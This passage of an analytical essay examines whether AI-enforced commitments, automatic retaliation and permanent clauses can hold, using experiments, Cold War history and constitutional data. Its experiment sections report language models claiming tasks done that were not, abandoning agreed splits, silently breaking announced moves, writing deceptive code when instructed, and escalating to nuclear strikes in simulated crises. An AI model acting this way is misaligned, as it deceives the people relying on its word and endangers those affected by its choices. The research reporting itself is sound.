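How reliable the treaty has to be depends on what each side expects without it. In Moorhouse's main example, two cautious powers each preferred a certain 5,000 units to an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Suppose a treaty gives a power 5,000 units if its rival keeps to it, but 1 unit if the rival breaks it. On Moorhouse's assumptions, the power should sign unless it thinks a breach is more than 46% likely. Almost any risk of a breach would deter a power that valued every unit equally. The powers that most want a treaty could therefore accept fairly weak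 evidence that it would hold.

### How well current systems keep their word

Experiments show how reliable today's language models are. They can't show what later systems could do, and none of the experiments involved rivals with much to lose.

Some promises are impossible to keep when they are made. A chatbot may agree to remind someone of something tomorrow when it can't run again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reports giving language models 293 requests of this kind in five set-ups with different tools. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done it in another 8.7%. Telling them what they couldn't do reduced the total failure rate from 45.9% to 25%.

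GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed only 4.4% of the time without tools, although it also graded the replies. The grading tended to overcount failures, but even after a generous correction the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. These were promises to users, and the models had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. A rival would still need to know whether an AI system that made a promise would be running when the time came and have the means to keep it.

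AI systems that can keep an agreement don't always do so. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (May 2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins had pairs of language models share a pool of resources over 720 games of four rounds each. The models exchanged up to five messages each and then chose at the same time what to buy. If their purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that players had abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds in which they bought too much.

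Sometimes an agent seemed to forget a split it had proposed itself. At other times it dropped the plan after noticing a more profitable purchase. The study can't cleanly separate confusion from deliberate cheating. In one pairing, Yao and colleagues showed each agent the other's projects in full, and the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Knowing what a partner wanted was therefore not enough to make these agents keep their agreements, though they never saw each other's code.

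*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-off games. Each model saw what every player, including itself, had publicly announced, then chose its move in private. The models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make these promises. Breaking them also carried no penalty, and Schelling would not have expected such announcements to bind anyone.

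Tests with visible code come closer to Tennenholtz's idea. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed language models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled as well. That accuracy would be enough to deter cheating at the stakes in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but not if a successful cheat were worth 200. The programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

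Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds, with each agent able to see the other's previous program. Agents told to use deception wrote code that seemed designed to mislead, which the other agents hardly ever did. Deception didn't earn them much more than their opponents earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simulated population could settle on either the cooperative agents or the deceptive ones. After the first round, the programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past behavior, which is what people usually rely on when deciding whom to trust.

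All these programs were short and written in Python. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models to read other agents' code, though only approximately. An AI system could avoid having to explain its own neural network by letting a short program act for it, but its rival would still have to check that the AI couldn't override the program.

### Threats are harder to prove than promises

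Most of these methods need the other side's help. A rival has to read the code, watch the training or pay for part of the arbitrator. It will do this for a promise it wants to rely on, but it has no reason to help make a threat against it believable. Leskelä compares this to human law, in which a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up a contract that binds him to kill his hostages. She concludes that AI systems may find it much easier to prove that they will cooperate than to extort.

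If Leskelä is right, better ways of making commitments would help the treaty-makers Moorhouse describes more than the bullies Kokotajlo describes. The builders of an arbitrator could also forbid it to vouch for threats. But two powers that had opened their systems to each other to verify a treaty might be unable to avoid seeing each other's threats too. Leskelä also makes an exception for mechanisms that a target can understand without help, such as automatic retaliation.

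## Does automatic retaliation deter?

Automatic retaliation avoids the main weakness Schelling found in threats, because a machine would carry out a threat even if the actor who made it no longer wanted to. But the machine would also retaliate after a false alarm.

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The United States would spend perhaps $10 billion on a buried device that could kill everyone on Earth, linked to a computer and hundreds of sensors. The computer would set off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought this looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing himself and his whole population.

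Kahn then imagined using the doomsday machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviets must not do, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviets would rush to build a machine of their own, and each side would race to publish its list first. The lists would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine. This scenario is a commitment race, which Kahn described almost sixty years before Kokotajlo named the problem.

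Kahn rejected the machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Giving leaders control of it would not help much, because no country would want to pay billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He also thought a rival might find the machine more provocative than anything short of an attack. He believed most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than build the machine.

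He expected neither superpower to build one, and his main practical reason was that both were fairly satisfied with the status quo. That reason applies less to an actor that expects to lose everything to a rival with better AI.

According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. Automation makes a threat more inexorable by making it less controllable. Kahn thought a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would destroy only the two rivals, had many of the same drawbacks, but he worried more about it because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

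### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling proposed a way to make a terrible threat believable without promising to carry it out. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. If one threatens to jump unless she gets her way, the other has little reason to believe her, because they would both die. She can make a more believable threat by moving closer to the edge, where she might slip, because she then only has to accept a risk of dying.

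Suppose the second climber would lose 1 by giving in and each climber would lose 100 in a fall. He should give in if he expects her to stay near the edge until the risk of a fall exceeds 1%. If winning is worth 3 to her, she can accept a risk of up to 3%, so she can outlast him. The contest is dangerous because neither knows how much risk the other will accept. Small risks also add up. If twenty such contests each carried a 2% risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall would be about a third.

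The climber can end the risk by stepping back once she has won, but a doomsday machine would remain dangerous after the dispute it was built for had ended.

### What Perimeter left to people

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", that came close to automatic retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes it as semiautonomous. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

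Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a similar account from David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter. In his account, senior leaders had to give permission in advance. If the sensors then detected nuclear strikes and all communications failed, the duty officers could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the ordinary nuclear missiles in their silos. In both accounts, people switched the system on and made the final decision, while the machinery handled detection and relayed the orders.

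*The Dead Hand* (2009), an online essay, raises the possibility that a version of the system needed no human decision. Much of the public evidence comes from a few retired Soviet officers. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) recounts that he was out of the room soon after raising the subject with another former official in Moscow.

Secrecy limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the system came into operation in 1985 and had been an open secret since 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A system the United States didn't know about could not add to the deterrence that known Soviet missiles already provided. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, called the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

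Thompson reports that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. But Yarynich and another Soviet source told him the main reason was that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could wait, because Perimeter would ensure retaliation even if he died. Only the Soviet leadership had to know about the system for it to serve that purpose.

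This explanation doesn't fit well with Yarynich's complaint about secrecy, and the evidence for it is the testimony of two people. But if it is right, guaranteed retaliation can make war less likely by removing a reason to launch in haste, even if it doesn't frighten the enemy.

The fear of sabotage was also reasonable. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Announcing an automatic system may therefore deter some attacks while showing an enemy what to disable first.

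### How much credibility automation adds

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against providing certain kinds of military help. Some read a vague warning, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

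Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. Automating explicit threats had a smaller, inconsistent effect, though all three studies found at least some evidence that it made them more credible or effective. Members of the public, but not the MPs, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. An automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague warning did.

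The participants were reacting to a story and did not have to decide whether to risk a real war. The story also established that retaliation would be automatic, which a real government would have to judge for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. A rival that suspects a hidden override has less reason to believe the threat, so automatic retaliation raises the same verification problem as other AI commitments.

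### Weighing attacks against false alarms

A threat that nobody can call off may prevent some deliberate attacks but cause some accidental wars. Suppose a country has a 0.5% chance of suffering a nuclear attack each year. A machine that retaliates automatically would reduce this to 0.1%, but it might also start a war because of a false alarm. If both kinds of war are equally bad, the machine makes the country safer only if the yearly chance of a false alarm starting a war is below 0.4%.

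The table shows the chance of at least one such war, whatever its cause.

| | Each year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| Machine with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Machine with a 0.2% chance | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| Machine with a 0.4% chance | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| Machine with a 1% chance | 1.1% | 10% | 42% | 67% |

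Even a machine that makes the country safer on balance will probably cause a disaster if it runs for long enough. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.2% a year, the chance of an accidental war is about 10% over 50 years and 18% over a century.

The break-even point is lower if the country also counts the harm to its rival. Suppose that without the machine, an attack destroys one country, while with the machine, any attack or false alarm destroys both. The machine is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a false alarm is below 0.15%.

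The machine may also outlast the reason for building it. If the two countries make peace after 20 years and neither would attack the other even without the machine, a machine with a 0.2% yearly chance of a false alarm still has a 15% chance of starting a war over the next 80 years. An off switch would solve this problem, but it would make the threat less credible during the rivalry.

Human judgment can reduce the number of accidents. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. In the example, an officer who caught nine in ten false alarms would reduce the yearly chance of accidental retaliation from 1% to 0.1%. Even if the chance of a real attack doubled to 0.2% because rivals suspected that he might not retaliate,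 the total yearly risk would fall from 1.1% to 0.3%.

Perimeter's requirements also gave some protection against false warnings of approaching missiles, because its sensors detected explosions that had already happened. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, might have set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership at the same time. If the system was already on, only the officers in the bunker could then have kept that accident from starting a nuclear war.

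### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on threats to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think such bids are relatively easy to sabotage, and that AI powers therefore already face this threat from one another.

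The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage is easier to threaten credibly than nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the country that threatened it, whereas sabotage could still prevent the harm, so a state that feared domination might have strong reason to carry it out. The threat therefore doesn't require a binding commitment. A promise not to sabotage a rival that limits its AI projects might require one, because the rival has little reason to limit them if they may be attacked anyway.

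Whether a state would want to carry out the threat depends on how well sabotage works and how likely it is to start a war. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm and a war would do it 200. Sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of starting a war. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the project has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. If the rival protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 67%. A state that expects its rival to add this protection has a reason to strike early, on weaker evidence, as in other conflicts over shifting power.

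The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If the builder thinks its project has a 10% chance of giving it dominance while its rival thinks the chance is 40%, the rival may attack a project that the builder considers harmless. From outside, a bid for dominance could look like ordinary commercial development. A decisive advance might also come from better algorithms running in hidden or widely scattered facilities, which would be hard to find and destroy. If AI progress became very fast, the rival might have little time to respond between seeing clear evidence of a bid for dominance and the bid succeeding.

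Sabotage may only delay a project, so a state might have to repeat it. If each attempt had a 10% chance of starting a war, five attempts would have a 41% chance of starting at least one. But a state can stop threatening sabotage at any time, so the arrangement need not close off later revision. If governments automated the attacks to keep up with fast-moving projects, they would face the same problem with false alarms as the builders of a doomsday machine.

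### Nuclear crises played by language models

If governments let AI systems advise them in a crisis, or act for them, deterrence will depend partly on how those systems respond to threats. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

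In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. The table shows how far each model escalated.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

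No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back off. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those that reached at least tactical use.

Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as deter it. Two copies of Claude that considered each other highly credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that found each other just as credible played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. These three games don't show that credibility itself caused the escalation.

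The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough won the game. A nuclear strike could therefore bring victory, and the models had no lives or cities to lose. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and the other as worried about looking weak. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played, but the set-up could still have made all of them more aggressive.

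The models' behaviour changed greatly with the scenario. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, and he expects newer models to replace these soon.

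No people played the game for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is some evidence that the high rates of escalation were not due only to Payne's rules, although the models in that study were even older.

His game didn't test automatic retaliation, because no model could bind itself to carry out a threat, but it did include accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was a mistake. At those rates, ten such actions would have a 40% to 80% chance of producing at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war. In one of these, GPT-5.2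 had ordered tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

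## How long have permanent political commitments lasted?

Founders and rulers have declared many laws, borders and alliances permanent, and many of these lasted less than a century. Political commitments have more often failed early than outlasted their purpose, whereas a doomsday machine could stay dangerous long after the dispute it was built for. AI enforcement might make declarations of permanence more reliable, but only if it removed whatever ended the earlier ones.

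### The lifespan of constitutions

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to list every constitution that independent states had adopted since 1789, and found 792. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Under a statistical model that accounts for constitutions still in force, a new one has an even chance of lasting 18 years. About 7% lasted less than two years.

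Other figures from the same project differ slightly. The paper gives the share of constitutions that survive 50 years as 19% in one place and 25% in another. The three researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, says that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. The publisher's page for the book gives nine years, probably a misprint, since it doesn't fit the paper's survival figures.

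The results depend on what counts as an ending. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as replaced only when a country changes it without following the constitution's own amendment procedure. Changes that follow the procedure count as amendments, however sweeping they are. South Korea completely rewrote its constitution for each of its six republics but did so through formal amendments, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Usually, though, replacements change much more than amendments do. Across 92 features, constitutions resemble their amended versions far more closely (a correlation of 0.98) than their replacements (0.53).

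The short average lifespan of constitutions therefore means that countries regularly break their own rules for changing them. The average ranges from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe, and it fell from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 afterwards. But the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones points out that countries in several regions, including Latin America, have written new constitutions much less often since 1945.

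Constitutions also seem to become more durable with age. Elkins and colleagues find that the risk of replacement peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five, and begins to settle only near fifty. If constitutions ended at a constant rate, with 19% surviving for 50 years, only about one in 770 would last for 200 years. Far fewer than 770 constitutions were written early enough to reach that age, yet the American constitution of 1789 and the Norwegian one of 1814 both have. Very old constitutions can still end, as Sweden's did when it was replaced in 1974 after 165 years.

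### Clauses meant to last for ever

An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that cannot be amended under the constitution's own terms. The idea is older than modern constitutions. Some ancient Greek cities threatened to outlaw or expel anyone who changed certain laws. In 1665, the king of Denmark and Norway gave himself absolute power under a law valid "for everlasting time", but absolute rule had ended in both countries by 1849. John Locke's 1669 constitution for the colony of Carolina was supposed to remain "sacred and unalterable", but the colony's assembly never ratified it.

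Three American states included clauses meant to be permanent in their first constitutions. In 1776 New Jersey made legislators swear never to repeal annual elections, trial by jury or certain religious freedoms. Delaware protected its whole declaration of rights the same year, and in 1777 Georgia made annual elections to its assembly "an unalterable rule". Georgia replaced its constitution after 12 years, Delaware after 16 and New Jersey after 68. Some of what the clauses protected has lasted much longer, such as trial by jury in New Jersey.

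These clauses have since become common. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai counted them for his doctoral thesis, *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014), later a book. He found that 212 of 742 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2015, or more than a quarter, included an unamendable provision at some point. The share was about a sixth for constitutions adopted before 1945, about a quarter for those adopted between then and 1988, and more than half for later ones.

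Roznai counted constitutions, including those no longer in force, so a country that has had ten constitutions appears ten times. A broader count found special entrenchment in about four in five of the constitutions in force at the end of 2015, but that figure includes clauses that only make certain amendments harder, or that forbid them for a few years or during a war.

An eternity clause usually ends with its constitution unless the next one repeats it. Roznai thinks this is right. A legislature amends the constitution with power the people have delegated to it, so the constitution can limit what the legislature may change, but not the people's own power to adopt a new constitution. Roznai avoids the term "eternity clause" for this reason.

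Forbidding amendments may shorten a constitution's life, because people who can't amend it have more reason to replace it. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment until 1838, but the country had adopted a new one by 1831. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer.

### Slavery and the Senate

The US Constitution originally protected three rules from amendment, two of them only until 1808. One required direct taxes to be divided among the states according to the census, and the other prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The protection therefore lasted its full term, during which slave traders brought tens of thousands more people into the country. The commitment held partly because opponents of the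 trade knew when they would be free to end it.

Under the third rule, which has no expiry date, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The rule has lasted since 1789, but its effect has changed. In 1790, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. There may also be ways around the rule. Some lawyers argue that, because it doesn't explicitly bar its own repeal, one amendment could repeal it and a second could then change the Senate. Another possible route is to leave every state its two senators but take away most of the Senate's powers.

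In early 1861, Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in the states. Seven slave states had already voted to secede, and supporters hoped the amendment would bring them back and keep others from leaving. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the guarantee "express, and irrevocable".

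The Corwin Amendment did not bring the seceding states back, and only a handful of states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. It did little to address the seceding states' fear of permanently losing power in the Union, or their wish to take slavery into new territories. In 1865, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, which the Corwin Amendment would have prevented if it had been ratified and obeyed.

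### What judges do with permanence

A clause can lose its force, or gain force its drafters never gave it, without any change in wording. Roznai observes in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017) that reinterpreting a constitution often changes more than formally amending it does.

In Honduras, a court removed a rule that the constitution had declared permanent. The 1982 constitution barred presidents from returning to office, declared the ban unamendable and removed from office anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of seeking re-election, and soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. In 2012, Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Politicians, including members of the governing party, later petitioned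 the chamber, and in 2015 it ruled that the ban violated basic rights and could not be applied. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

Mexico has limited its presidents more successfully without an eternity clause. Elkins and colleagues say the one-term limit in its 1917 constitution has never been successfully breached, and they credit the constitution's great legitimacy. The limit was nearly breached in the 1920s, when Álvaro Obregón got it relaxed and won a second election, but an assassin killed him before he could take office. Elsewhere in Latin America, presidents have often removed the limits on their power. Getúlio Vargas declared Brazil's constitution void in 1937, when it would have barred his re-election the next year, and Hugo Chávez replaced Venezuela's in 1999.

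Indian judges created a permanent rule that is not in the constitution's text. In 1973, the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six that parliament could amend the constitution but not destroy its "basic structure". Three years later, Indira Gandhi's government passed an amendment declaring that parliament's power to amend had no limits. The court struck it down in 1980, and in 2015 it used the same doctrine to reject an amendment that would have changed how judges are appointed. Courts in Bangladesh, Colombia and other countries have also found implied limits on amendments. Because no text defines the doctrine, later judges can expand or narrow it.

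Germany's eternity clause, Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, is the best-known permanent political commitment still in force. The people who drafted it had seen the Weimar Republic collapse. It forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. Parliament has amended the rest of the constitution more than fifty times, and the Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment for violating the clause. The Basic Law can also be replaced, since under its final article it will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

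A permanent rule can restrict debate as well as legislation. Germany's constitution allows the constitutional court to ban parties that try to abolish the "free democratic basic order". *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) explains how the court narrowed that power in 2017, when it declined to ban a neo-Nazi party that had little chance of success. The court also said that the eternity clause, Article 79(3), protects more than democracy requires. A country can be democratic with a king or without a federal system, so a party may campaign for either change, even though the clause forbids parliament to make it.

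Turkish courts have gone much further to protect their country's permanent rules. According to a study cited in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Turkey banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019. These were either Kurdish parties accused of threatening the country's territorial unity or parties accused of promoting political Islam. Some had held many seats in parliament or belonged to governing coalitions. Turkish politicians who openly argued that parts of their permanent rules were a mistake might have had their party banned, whereas German politicians can say this about their eternity clause. Someone worried about closing off reflection should therefore consider how courts enforce a permanent rule as well as how long it lasts.

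Courts now have to decide fairly often whether a constitutional amendment is itself constitutional. The political scientist Michael Hein collected 153 such decisions made by European courts between 1945 and 2016.

### Perpetual treaties

Treaties depend more on the parties themselves than constitutions do, because courts and police usually enforce constitutions. In 1502, James IV of Scotland and Henry VII of England signed a Treaty of Perpetual Peace. The pope backed it with the threat of excommunication, which gave each king a commitment to a third party of the kind Schelling recommended. But Scotland also had an old alliance with France, and when Henry VIII invaded France in 1513, James could not honour both commitments. He invaded England despite the pope's threat and died at the Battle of Flodden, 11 years after signing the treaty.

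The marriage arranged along with the treaty did more for peace than the treaty itself. James married Henry VII's daughter, and in 1603 their great-grandson inherited the English throne, which put both countries under one king.

England's alliance with Portugal has lasted since 1386, and the two countries had signed an earlier treaty in 1373. The alliance survived partly because neither country always insisted that the other honour it. Portugal was under Spanish kings from 1580 to 1640, and for part of that time Spain and England were at war. In 1890, Britain threatened Portugal to make it withdraw from disputed land in Africa. Portugal stayed neutral in the Second World War, although it let Britain use bases in the Azores under the alliance. When India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961, Britain did not fight to get it back. A stricter alliance might have forced one country into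 a war it did not want, or ended when that country refused.

In 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed that Belgium would be "perpetually neutral". France and Prussia fought each other in 1870 without entering Belgium. The guarantee lasted 75 years, until Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 to reach France. Britain declared war the same day. The guarantee did not prevent the invasion, but it gave Britain a reason to join the war, which left Germany with another enemy to fight.

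The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to last indefinitely, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, arguing that it needed defences against new threats, and left the following June. Although the exit clause made this departure lawful and predictable, Russia responded the next day by saying that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another arms control treaty.

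### Pledges by AI companies

AI companies have made promises that are easier to undo than any of these treaties. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

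The company had written the original policy itself, so it could change the policy without anyone else's consent. The change is also consistent with a race, in which a company that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. A pledge to pause only if competitors do the same would avoid that problem, but each company would need to know whether the others were pausing.

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks this shared promise may face criticism from the other signatories, but it can otherwise leave about as easily as Anthropic changed its own policy.

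### Why permanence ended

The table sorts some of these commitments by how they ended. Ages for those still in force run to 2026.

| Commitment | Lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Scottish peace (1502) | 11 years | One side broke it, and the third party could not enforce it |
| Georgia's "unalterable" annual elections (1777) | 12 years | A new constitution replaced it |
| US protection of slave imports (1789) | 19 years | It expired as planned |
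| Belgian neutrality (1839) | 75 years | A guarantor invaded |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 30 years | One side left lawfully |
| Honduran ban on re-election (1982) | 33 years | A court set it aside |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Under 3 years | The company revised its policy |
| Anglo-Portuguese alliance (1386) | 640 years | Still in force |
| Equal votes in the US Senate (1789) | 237 years | Still in force |
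| Germany's eternity clause (1949) | 77 years | Still in force |
| India's basic structure doctrine (1973) | 53 years | Still in force |

The categories overlap. The Honduran court could reinterpret the constitution partly because Congress had changed the judges, and the treaty of 1502 failed both because two promises conflicted and because nobody could enforce it. The table also can't show which cause is most common, because these are famous cases, not a random sample. Elkins and colleagues provide better evidence for constitutions, most of which ended when they were replaced.

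### What the survivors can't show

People remember the Anglo-Portuguese alliance because it survived, while most other treaties of perpetual friendship are obscure. If countries signed 1,000 perpetual treaties and each had a 1% chance of ending every year, one or two would probably still be in force after 640 years. Those would look remarkably durable even though they had been as likely to end as the rest.

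A clause may also survive because nobody has seriously tried to change what it protects. Few German politicians want to abolish democracy or human dignity, so no government has had both the votes and the will to defy Article 79(3). Hungary had no comparable protection when Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution in 2011. Some people hoped the Constitutional Court would declare later amendments unconstitutional, but the government weakened the court before it could do so.

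Failures of permanent clauses can also mislead, because countries often adopt these clauses when their constitutions are most likely to collapse. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, notes that they appeal strongly to countries emerging from war or dictatorship. Those countries would have a high risk of constitutional collapse with or without a permanent clause. Measuring the clause's effect would require comparing similar countries that did and did not adopt one.

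An eternity clause that eventually fails may still have protected a rule for a long time by making it harder to change. Suppose a rule would have a 10% chance of being repealed each year if a simple majority could repeal it, and an eternity clause reduces that to 2% because opponents must replace the whole constitution or win over the courts. After 20 years, the rule has a 67% chance of surviving, compared with 12% without the clause. After a century, though, that chance falls to about 13% even with the clause.

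Founders often need a rule to protect a new democracy only through its first few elections, when it may be in most danger. But temporary protection can also preserve an injustice for a generation, as the slave-trade clause in the US Constitution did.

### Which causes could AI remove?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future because advanced AI might remove its main causes. The paper lists these as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion, but says the list may be incomplete.

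AI enforcement would probably help most when a government's own members try to replace its constitution. Vargas could void Brazil's constitution because the army and officials went along with him. If AI systems had been doing the work of those soldiers and officials, and had kept following the old constitution, his declaration would have had little effect.

AI systems could also make reinterpretation harder. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that we can't determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. A stored AI mind that had discussed many such cases with a constitution's founders could give an answer. An institution could guard against errors by briefing several copies differently and letting them debate or taking a majority vote. If such a system had interpreted the constitution, a Honduran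 president could not have changed the result by appointing new judges, unless he could change which AI system counted as the judge.

Conquest is a harder threat to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. *AGI and Lock-in* says that foreign intervention would stop mattering if the world were highly unified, for example under a world government. In a multipolar world, a country with an AI system that perfectly enforced its constitution would still lose if a stronger country invaded. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without attacking it. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

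Removing one threat to a commitment may not make it last much longer, because the others remain. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A hypothetical commitment that faces five independent threats, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year, lasts about 20 years on average. If AI removes one of the threats, the average rises to 25 years. Removing four raises it to 100 years, and only removing all five would make the commitment permanent.

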